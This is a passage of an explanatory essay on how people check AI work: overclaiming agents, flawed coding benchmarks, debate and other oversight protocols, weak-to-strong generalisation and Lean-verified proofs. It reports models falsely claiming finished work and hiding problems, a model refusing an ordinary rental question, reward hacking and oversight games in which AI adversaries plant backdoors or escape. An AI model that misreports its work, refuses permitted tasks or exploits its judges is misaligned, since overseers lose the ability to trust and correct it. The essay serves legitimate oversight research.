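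Ryan Greenblatt described the problem in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay published in April 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually difficult tasks with little supervision. The models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems with their work. This happened mostly on larger tasks and on work that a program couldn't easily check. They tended to skip the trickier parts, where it wasn't immediately clear whether the work had been done.

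Greenblatt suspects the cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. Adding a second AI reviewer helped, but a confident write-up could mislead it too. The reviewers' scores were sometimes surprisingly unrelated to real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less. But when he asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. He saw no sign of deliberate sabotage.

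This is one researcher's experience with models near the edge of their abilities, and he says closely supervised work on ordinary software would show fewer problems. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. He thought it would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

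Other researchers have found the same behaviour using different methods. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a purpose-built benchmark and found that agents often left work undone and were commonly misleading about it. Its possible explanation fits the worked example. On easy tasks, an agent that says it has finished usually has, so rewarding the claim also rewards the work. On harder tasks, the work takes more effort, but claiming to have finished still takes very little.

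*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) lists 235 claims that overstated success, of which 110 overstated how complete the work was. In one case, an agent had to give database tables the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Its code passed two tests and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but in some circumstances the code stopped before creating the indexes.

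*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected complaints from users, including 679 in which an agent had misrepresented its own actions. One user later found that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it said it had updated. The complaints don't measure how often agents make false reports in everyday use. They also leave out every case the user never discovered, in which the false report earned approval.

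### Tests that give the wrong verdict

Replacing human judges with automatic checks avoids errors caused by flattery and fatigue, but the checks contain errors of their own. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems, shows how hard these errors are to remove. In each problem, a model must fix a fault in real software, and its fix is run against tests to see whether it works. OpenAI had three experts review each problem before releasing the set in 2024.

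OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that would reject correct work. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

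The audit selected problems that models had failed, so its 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It found errors in about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the rest may contain more. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects equally good alternatives, so the scores partly measured memorization.

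OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers working separately put the number at 249 (34.1%). A separate audit, described in the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

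Most of these faults cause tests to reject good work, which wastes training signal. A test that passes an incomplete fix is more dangerous for training. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, while the AI agents that reviewed them put the figure at 4.1%. Even people and agents who are looking for faulty tests don't agree on how many there are.

A faulty test also makes systematic errors, since it usually gives the same wrong result every time a developer runs it. The damage is limited if each test has a different fault, because the model has no general pattern to learn. It is greater if many tests share a weakness, such as checking only simple cases, as the tests behind Wen's programming reward did by design.

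Developers can repair a test or a reward once they know it is wrong. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that developers could still do this with the models of its time, because a person could read a record of what a model had done, decide whether it was bad and correct the training. It warns that later systems may have faults too subtle for people to catch. People eventually found each of the failures described here through a better check than the one that had approved the work: an answer key, a closer reading of the code or a few days of public use. The evidence so far therefore can't show how many convincing errors remain undiscovered.

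## Ways to train AI on tasks people cannot judge

For tasks that have no better check, developers can use scalable oversight, or they can train the model on tasks that people can check and rely on the good behaviour generalising to the rest.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Amplification, which Christiano and two colleagues proposed in 2018, begins with a person who can answer simple questions and a model that has learned to imitate that person. To answer a harder question, the person splits it into parts, gives each part to a copy of the model and combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model can help the person answer even harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

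Suppose the question is whether a hospital should replace its scanner. One copy could work out the running costs, another could check the fault records, and a third could estimate how many patients a new machine would serve. The person only has to weigh three short answers. This works if people can split hard tasks into pieces they can solve in a manageable time, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls factored cognition. It works less well for an expert's hunch that a machine is about to fail, because the hunch may not split into parts.

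*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes recursive reward modelling, which uses AI assistants to evaluate work instead of doing it. To rate a bridge design, a person might use one assistant to check the load calculations and another to look for breaches of the building code. People trained each assistant on its own narrower task, which was easier to judge, and may have used simpler assistants to help. The person's rating then becomes the reward for the model that designs bridges. An assistant's errors can carry over to the models trained with its help. If the load checker always overlooks the same kind of weak joint, the design model can learn to produce it.

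### The rules of debate

Debate gives an opposing model the job of finding flaws in an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes both models to win more often.

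The two debating models may give the same answer, so the rules never require a model to defend a lie. After training, the developer can ask a single model for its answer without holding a debate. Most training debates don't need a human judge, because another model can learn to predict human judges' verdicts.

Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because Bob had an incentive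 to name a better one if he knew of it.

The proposal depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar's story has to fit everything the opponent might bring up, because a single contradiction refutes it. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a picture of a cat or a dog that only the debaters could see. Each debater could reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice truthfully says that a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob has to invent something else that is green, such as a blade of grass. Alice can answer that grass would continue above or below the spot, and sooner or later Bob has to lie about a pixel that Alice can reveal. They found it extremely difficult to lie against an opponent who knew how to play, but they left formal experiments for later and said that the claim has to be tested in each setting.

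The paper reports one formal experiment, which involved no people or language. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When it saw six random pixels of the digit, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two programs that could see the whole image argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest one had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, and 74.4% when the dishonest one could change its answer during the game. Neither program could lie about a pixel, which made the experiment more favourable to honesty than most arguments are.

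People may be worse judges than the classifier. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who already believes something false might keep believing it whatever the honest debater says. The judge might also not understand the dispute, for example when two models argue about one step in a proof thousands of pages long. Debate can narrow the disagreement to a single inference, but that inference may still use concepts the judge doesn't know.

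### One path through 10,000 facts

Suppose Alice claims that a city spent a certain total on road repairs last year. The total is the sum of 10,000 invoices. A judge who spent one minute on each invoice would need about 167 hours to check her claim.

Alice arranges the invoices in a tree with four levels. The total splits into ten subtotals of 1,000 invoices each, every subtotal splits into ten smaller ones, and so on down to single invoices.

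1. Alice states the ten subtotals for 1,000 invoices each. The judge confirms that they add up to her total. Bob points to one that he says is false.
2. Alice splits that subtotal into ten groups of 100 invoices. The judge adds them up, and Bob points to one group.
3. Alice splits that group into ten groups of ten, the judge adds again, and Bob points again.
4. Alice states the ten individual amounts. The judge adds them up, Bob points to one, and the judge looks at that invoice.

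The judge has done four short sums and read one invoice. If Alice's total is wrong and her sums add up, at least one subtotal must be wrong at every level, so Bob can always follow the error down to an invoice that doesn't match. If her total is right and she answers truthfully, Bob can't win, whichever subtotal he challenges. With ten times as many invoices, the judge needs only one more step.

The single path is convincing only because Bob chose it. If one invoice is false and the judge picks a path at random, the judge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching that invoice.

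### What ideal debate can settle

Irving and colleagues used the theory of P and NP to describe how far this could go. Let the judge be a fast checking program H and let q be the question. H can settle the problems in P alone, and those in NP if one model offers a piece of evidence x. Debate adds a reply. The answer is now yes if Alice has a statement x that survives every possible reply y from Bob:

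∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Checking every line of play would take astronomically long, but two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game in front of a judge who only knows how to count the score.

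The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies H without mistakes. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real models to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge doesn't by itself set a low limit on what debate can settle, but it doesn't establish how close real debaters and judges come to the ideal.

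A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), counts the bits (single yes-or-no symbols) of a debate that a judge must read. For a computation with s elementary steps, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. With about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob chose and three more to check its result against its two inputs. This proof also gives the debaters unlimited power, so Bob always knows where to point.

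### When neither debater can find the flaw

The case in which Bob doesn't know where to point came up in experiments. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems between human debaters, with human judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One way was to say something ambiguous and choose its meaning later, once it was clear which meaning would help. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater that hadn't seen the later part of the debate, so a change of meaning would show up as a contradiction.

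They found no rule to stop what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion without knowing which step is false. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the conclusion were true, and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater assumes that claim, defends it in the same way, and keeps going. After enough rounds, the argument contains some false claims that sound like everything else in it. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, so there must be a flaw somewhere, but can't find it.

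Barnes and Christiano gave a simplified example from arithmetic. A quick test can show that a very large number has factors without revealing what they are. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, and argues that it has none below a certain size and none above it. At least one of those two claims is false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, it could factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. The false physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

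The judge can't solve the problem by assigning the burden of proof. If Bob must point to the exact flaw, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. If Bob only has to say that there is probably a flaw somewhere, he can say so about any long argument, including a correct one. Suppose Alice's argument depends on 10,000 facts, each with an independent 99.99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is only about 37%, so an honest Alice who admits to that much doubt about each fact would lose under the second rule.

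Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw or would need many flaws to fail. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 facts and fails only if at least 100 are false. If 100 are false, checking 300 facts at random would find a false one about 95% of the time. If a single false fact is enough to overturn the conclusion, the same 300 checks would find it only 3% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believed many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind, and that this problem affects amplification as well as debate.

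One solution is to make Alice write everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* presented rules under which an honest debater can always win with a realistic amount of computing, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. For a large program, this means documenting how and why every piece of the code works. This extra work removes much of the efficiency that made debate attractive, though the judge still reads only a small part of the argument.

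### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) kept the tree but changed Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims as before. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to say which one is false. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks his number is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She then breaks that subclaim down, and they continue until they reach a statement that a person can judge. Alice scores points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, with more points for larger errors, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

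Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only about 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, his error falls to 0.01 at most, and after four levels to 0.0001. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument that would have won under the older rules.

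Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy a dishonest prover uses, an estimator with comparable computing power can keep her average winnings low. They also proved that an honest prover can win, but only under two assumptions. The first is that she can correctly answer every question she breaks the problem into. This assumption excludes knowledge that a model can use but can't break into steps.

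The second assumption is stability. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a small number. For example, suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and 8 out of 12 did. If errors reverse two of those eight findings at random, each has a ¼ chance of being reversed, but the conclusion is certain to fail because six out of 12 is not a majority. The probability has grown from ¼ to 1, so ρ is 4.

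The road-repair total is much less stable, because one wrong subtotal makes the whole total wrong. With ten subtotals, ρ is 10, the maximum for an argument with ten parts. The proof guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a tree with d levels. In a four-level tree, that is about one part in 1,000 when ρ is 4 and one part in 100,000 when ρ is 10, on a scale where the last round is worth at most one. A reward that small would be hard to detect among random variation in training. The proof's limit on Bob's computing also grows eightfold with each added subclaim. These are worst-case figures, and results may be better in practice, but they suggest that the method suits conclusions with many independent supports better than long chains of steps that must all be correct.

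If Alice can find only unstable arguments, her claim fails under the rules even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but people lose the use of a correct answer. They argue that we should in any case distrust conclusions that depend very precisely on many vague judgements. That is reasonable for weighing medical studies but less so for software, where one wrong character can break an otherwise correct program.

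The result is mathematical and not yet a tested training method. The July 2026 version reports that the definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem, and it corrects the definition. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving, one of the protocol's inventors, still said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

### Weak overseers and strong opponents

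Experimental results are less encouraging than the theorems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an adversary. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating, a scoring system from chess, on a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They also gave each model separate ratings as overseer and adversary in each game, and fitted lines relating those ratings to general ability.

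They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseer started 400 points below the adversary. In chess, a player 400 points below an opponent should score about one point in eleven games. They let the overseer work in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Stages help only if each is very reliable, because they all have to succeed. Three stages that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time.

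| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, as a group of villagers, which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that someone added to a program on purpose | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

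Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games at this gap, but its judge does barely better than chance, since, as Engels and colleagues point out, a judge who tosses a coin picks the correct side half the time. Success rates fall further against stronger adversaries, except in debate, where the rate levels off near 50%.

The slopes of the lines are more encouraging for debate. On one set of questions, more capable models were better judges but weren't noticeably better at winning as debaters. If that holds more widely, judges would improve without facing more persuasive debaters. On another set, more capable models weren't much better in either role. In the code game, more capable models more often wrote a hidden fault that worked, but their faults were no harder for the overseer to spot.

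These games are a rough guide to real oversight. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and this may look different from misbehaviour that training has produced. Many of the hidden faults would also have been obvious to a human programmer. The percentages come from extending fitted lines to ideal chains of overseers, which nobody has run. Even so, the percentages count against the assumption that a weaker judge can supervise a much stronger model simply because the rules of the game favour honesty.

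Models may also not be good enough at arguing yet. Irving said in the 2026 interview that their accuracy decays after a few turns of reasoning, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange dozens of points. The road-repair dispute takes four turns from each side, and a dispute over a large program could take many more. Results with today's models are therefore weak evidence of whether debate will work with stronger ones. Debate may fail now because the models argue poorly, or succeed because they can't yet build the arguments that would defeat the method.

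### People and AI raters together

More simply, a developer can let an AI judge the cases that are easy for it and send the rest to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's model. Raters had to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate.

An AI rater that could search the web judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, while individual people judged 75.1% correctly and a majority vote among several people 80.6%. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the runs agreed, the human majority was more accurate than the AI, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the others to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

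The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. The best was to show them the search results and quotations that the AI had found. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Combining AI verdicts with votes from people who had this evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

When people saw the AI's reasoning along with its verdict, they did better when the AI was right but accepted its mistakes when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. A short form of debate, in which people saw one argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate", didn't help either. It had only one turn, so neither side could answer the other, and it is weak evidence about full debate. According to Jain and colleagues' review, earlier debate experiments found benefits only when the debaters knew something the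 judge didn't.

As people gained practice, even the best form of help, showing them the AI's evidence, no longer made a significant difference. In a later round, people were right 82.7% of the time without assistance, and less often when they saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the help improves accuracy, which requires a supply of sentences with trusted verdicts.

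Jain and colleagues had such verdicts because skilled human raters supplied them, so the task was within human ability. The experiment shows that AI can make expensive checking cheaper and more accurate, but not that people and AI together can judge work that nobody could otherwise judge. The method also depends on the AI being unsure about the sentences it is likely to get wrong. If it is confidently wrong about a whole class of sentences, no person will see them.

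### How far scalable oversight could reach

Scalable oversight works best for assisted checking, where a person can recognise a flaw once someone points it out. It can also reduce a long review to a few disputed points. It could help somewhat with tasks where people can judge only the outcome. In a debate about a pension reform, one model might point out that the other's forecast assumes a birth rate no country has had for decades, and a judge could look that up. But the judge would still lack the 30 years of results, and two honest experts might still disagree at the end.

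Debate between AI systems makes evidence easier to find, but it helps least when nobody has evidence that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues remarked that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Similarly, an opponent that can't find a secret message in a picture has nothing to show the judge.

### Learning from tasks people can check

Barnes and Christiano saw two broad ways of knowing something, by reasoning step by step or by learning patterns from data. Debate can check the first kind of knowledge. But if a model has learned from millions of examples to predict that a certain alloy will crack, there may be no chain of reasons to debate. Barnes and Christiano thought that when debate can't verify any argument for a decision, people would need to trust what the model had learned from its data. This leads to the approach based on generalisation.

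This approach can in principle apply to any task, including those with no usable check, because it doesn't require anyone to judge answers to the hard task. But it is hard to tell whether the training worked, because people may rate a convincing wrong answer to that task as highly as a right one.

Researchers can study the problem by putting a weak AI model in the place of the human. The weak model acts as a teacher and labels examples, making mistakes as it goes. A stronger model, the student, trains on those labels. The researchers then compare the student with the ceiling, which is the score that the same strong model gets when it trains on correct labels. The recovered share of performance is:

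(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the share is 15/30, or one half. The share is zero if the student only matched its teacher, and one if it reached the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

A student that recovers a high share of the gap can still make many errors. With the same teacher and ceiling, a student that recovers 80% of the gap is right 84% of the time and gets about one answer in six wrong. The measure also becomes unreliable when teacher and ceiling are close. If they are two percentage points apart, a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy changes the share by 50 percentage points.

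A student model can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot before the training begins, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which of its abilities to use. If a teacher labeling film reviews as positive or negative makes scattered mistakes, a capable student may still learn the real difference between praise and complaint. But the student can also learn a consistent error, such as always taking sarcasm for praise, and it can learn the blind spots of human judges in the same way.

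Burns and colleagues at OpenAI carried out the best-known experiment of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, to supervise GPT-4. The stronger models in the study consistently did better than the weaker models that supervised them. When the researchers added a training term that favored GPT-4's own confident answers over the weaker model's conflicting ones, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, so the weak supervision brought out much but not all of its ability. The method recovered much less of the stronger model's ability when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is the task that matters most for training from human feedback.

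Those models are now several generations old, so little can be inferred from their scores about current systems. A more lasting problem is that the comparison may make the method look better than it is. A strong model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors. The student's training data may also have included the correct answers, because people had already written about similar tasks, whereas nobody will have written the answers to a task that is beyond everyone.

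### Training without human labels

If a weak teacher's labels mainly draw out what a model has already learned, the teacher may be unnecessary. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested this by having a model label the examples itself. The method searches for a set of labels in which the model assigns each label a high probability given all the others, and no two labels contradict each other. The researchers then train the model on that set.

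This method worked about as well as training on correct labels, and better than training on labels from ordinary human raters, in tests of checking solutions to school mathematics problems and recognising common misconceptions. A reward model produced the same way, for training a chat assistant, did better than one trained on human ratings.

This is stronger evidence for generalisation than a student beating a deliberately weak teacher, because here the less effective labels came from people. The method also avoids teaching the model the particular mistakes that human raters make. But labels can be perfectly consistent with each other and still answer the wrong question. If a model represents what most people believe more clearly than what is true, a search for consistent labels could find the popular answers. The method worked for concepts the model already represented clearly, such as whether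 a calculation is correct, but it could not find an arbitrary personal preference that the model had no basis for guessing. Researchers could tell these cases apart because they had the right answers to compare with.

Training a model to be consistent can help with one kind of oversight but weaken another. Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, described work there in which a different form of consistency training accidentally made models' written reasoning harder to follow. A lighter form of the training fixed this.

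### Irving and Amodei on good behaviour past human level

Two of the three people who proposed debate in 2018 disagreed about how much it would be needed. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, argued about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 and sketched their positions on a blackboard. As Irving tells it, Amodei thought that developers could train a model on plenty of good behaviour, make it more capable, and expect the good behaviour to carry over. Irving expected a sharp change somewhere between human ability and far beyond it. All the training data comes from below the change, so it can't show what happens above. (This is Irving's account, and Amodei might put his own view differently.)

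Irving's distrust comes partly from experience. Around 2022 he worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a chatbot that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. The team then trained it to write poetry. It still avoided racism when answering questions, but this did not carry over to its poetry, and it would write horribly racist poems.

The interviewer, Tom Reed, replied that Sparrow was a weak model, and that a far more capable one would surely see that a rule against racism also covers poems. Irving agreed that generalisation probably improves as models do. But he said that Claude Fable, a 2026 model from Anthropic, had just refused to answer an ordinary question about his rental contract because it mistook the question for some kind of cyberattack. He didn't think developers should count on improvement as much as they do.

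People can judge the tasks in both stories. Anybody can recognise a racist poem or a silly refusal, and the developers can then add the missing examples to the training data. Sparrow shows that good behaviour can fail to carry over even between two tasks that people can check easily. It doesn't show that there is a particular failure at the point where tasks become too hard for people to judge. But the repair depended on someone noticing the problem, which may not happen on harder tasks.

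Irving's better argument for a break comes from Go. If a program trains against an opponent of fixed strength, it soon learns moves that work only against that opponent, and a stronger player will beat it badly. He has noticed this in his own play after too many games against weaker players. A human judge is also an opponent of fixed strength. While the model is weaker than the judge, the easiest way to earn approval is usually to do the work better. Once the model is stronger, exploiting the judge's weaknesses may be easier. If so, its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to how it will behave now.

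Research on how models' traits are linked gives the optimistic case some support. Language models learn from human writing, in which a person who is careless about one thing tends to be careless about others. Irving described a well-known experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws, and the model also began to express admiration for dictators. He said that OpenAI had more recently found the same effect in the other direction, where training on a range of good behaviour improved the model's conduct elsewhere. If training some good traits also strengthens others, developers may be able to get good behaviour where they can't check it by training it where they can.

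The same finding means that mistakes in training on easy tasks are more harmful. If a faulty test rewards a model for cheating at programming, the harm may spread beyond programming. Irving also warned that heavy training could break the links between traits, and that links learned from human writing will have to change somehow in a system far more capable than any human.

Irving did describe how Amodei's hope could come true. Developers increasingly use models to help supervise the next models. If a model is close enough to good, it will use its role in training to improve its successor, and small faults will shrink with each generation. Irving compared this to a basin that pulls a system towards good behaviour. A model that starts outside the basin may instead exploit its rewards a little more each time and pass that tendency on to its successor. He said developers are relying on a mixture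 of character training, scalable oversight and close monitoring to keep models inside the basin, and that this could work.

Nobody knows how close is close enough. Irving thought that a perfectly good, highly capable model could probably supervise the training of all its predecessors safely, perhaps even with today's methods. Developers have to work in the other order, using weaker and less reliable models to supervise the training of stronger ones. Since they can't yet test a system far beyond human ability, he suggested small experiments that each reproduce one expected obstacle, and mathematical models of training in which researchers can prove that a method works or fails. Such work can reveal problems early, as when the obfuscated-arguments problem appeared in debates between people years before any AI could argue well enough to cause it.

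## Where human checking stands now

Outside research experiments, people mostly check AI's work with older and simpler methods than debate. They run a proof checker or a test suite, read the code, or approve an agent's actions one at a time. Every field also has work that nobody checks, which may be because people can't judge it, don't have time, or have chosen not to look.

One way to tell the causes apart is to imagine giving a competent reviewer a month with the work and a good reason to find its faults. If the reviewer would still get it wrong, people lack the ability to check it. If the reviewer would get it right but nobody could spare the month, people lack the time. If somebody could easily have paid for the review and didn't, the missing check was a choice. Only the first two causes count towards the limit of human evaluation.

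### What a proof checker guarantees

Checking has changed fastest in mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. The model wrote ordinary proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. By September, the company was publishing proofs with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics.

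A theorem in Lean has two parts, a statement and a proof. The statement sets out what the theorem claims and defines every term in it. The proof derives that claim in steps, each of which must follow from a definition, an earlier result or a basic rule of logic. A small program at the core of Lean checks the steps and rejects the proof if any of them fails. It applies the same rules to every step, however long or persuasively written the proof is.

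An author can leave gaps in a Lean proof, but they are easy to find. The keyword "sorry" marks a missing step and lets the rest go through, and authors can add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A reader can have Lean list both. If the list shows nothing unusual, the theorem is true as stated in Lean, barring a bug in Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of unsolved problems, accepts only Lean proofs because other ways of checking answers to open problems sometimes pass wrong answers and fail right ones.

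People still have to check the formal statement in Lean, because it may not mean what they intended. Small conventions can change its meaning. Among Lean's counting numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers, so (a − b) + b does not always equal a. A worse mistake is to write conditions that nothing can satisfy. If someone wants to prove that every fluid of a certain kind behaves badly, but accidentally describes a kind that can't exist, Lean will accept a proof because there is no counterexample, and the theorem will be true but worthless.

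Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. An OpenAI model's solution to a geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. Most of the extra length came from a deep earlier result that the proof relied on and nobody had yet put into Lean. To learn what the code proves, a person can skip nearly all of it and read just the statement and its definitions. The benchmark fixes the Lean statement before a model starts work, so the model can't prove something easier instead.

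### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

OpenAI announced an answer on 8 September 2026 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. An unreleased model had proved that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can break down in this way while its energy stays finite. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version of the proof.

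Nobody could have followed this work as it happened. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on the way to the proof, and reading each one for a minute would take a person 45,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. This hardly affects whether the theorem is true, because Lean checks the finished proof, not the messages that led to it. But it could matter for questions a proof checker can't settle, such as whether de-identified data from two mathematicians' use of OpenAI's products had helped to improve its models. The two had been working on a related problem, and OpenAI said this was unlikely but possible.

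Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result, but that further scrutiny was still to come. Formal acceptance will take longer, because the Clay Institute requires a solution to appear in an approved academic outlet and then withstand a period of examination, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

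*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), the first close examination, found that OpenAI's written proof doesn't match its Lean code, but found no problem with the theorem. In one place, the written proof claims to limit the size of a function's derivatives (its rates of change) up to order m by using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest result in Lean needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. In another place, the written proof and the code put different limits on an effect of the fluid's pressure and reach them by different arguments.

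In a smaller example of this from the same paper, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof rewrote the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1 and the original equals 1. The researchers asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took that as confirmation of the original argument would have been wrong.

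So a Lean certificate covers the theorem and the Lean proof, but not the paper that people will read and build on. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

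Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, a task they rank as harder than Turing's problem of deciding which programs stop. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as Bastounis and colleagues did within a month of the release. They did so with AI assistance. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma that worried them, it took less than four minutes to identify the extra derivative and the lines of code responsible, which they could then confirm for themselves. This suggests that neither ability nor time prevented OpenAI from making the same comparison before it published, and that it appears to have chosen not to.

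### The 722 manuscripts

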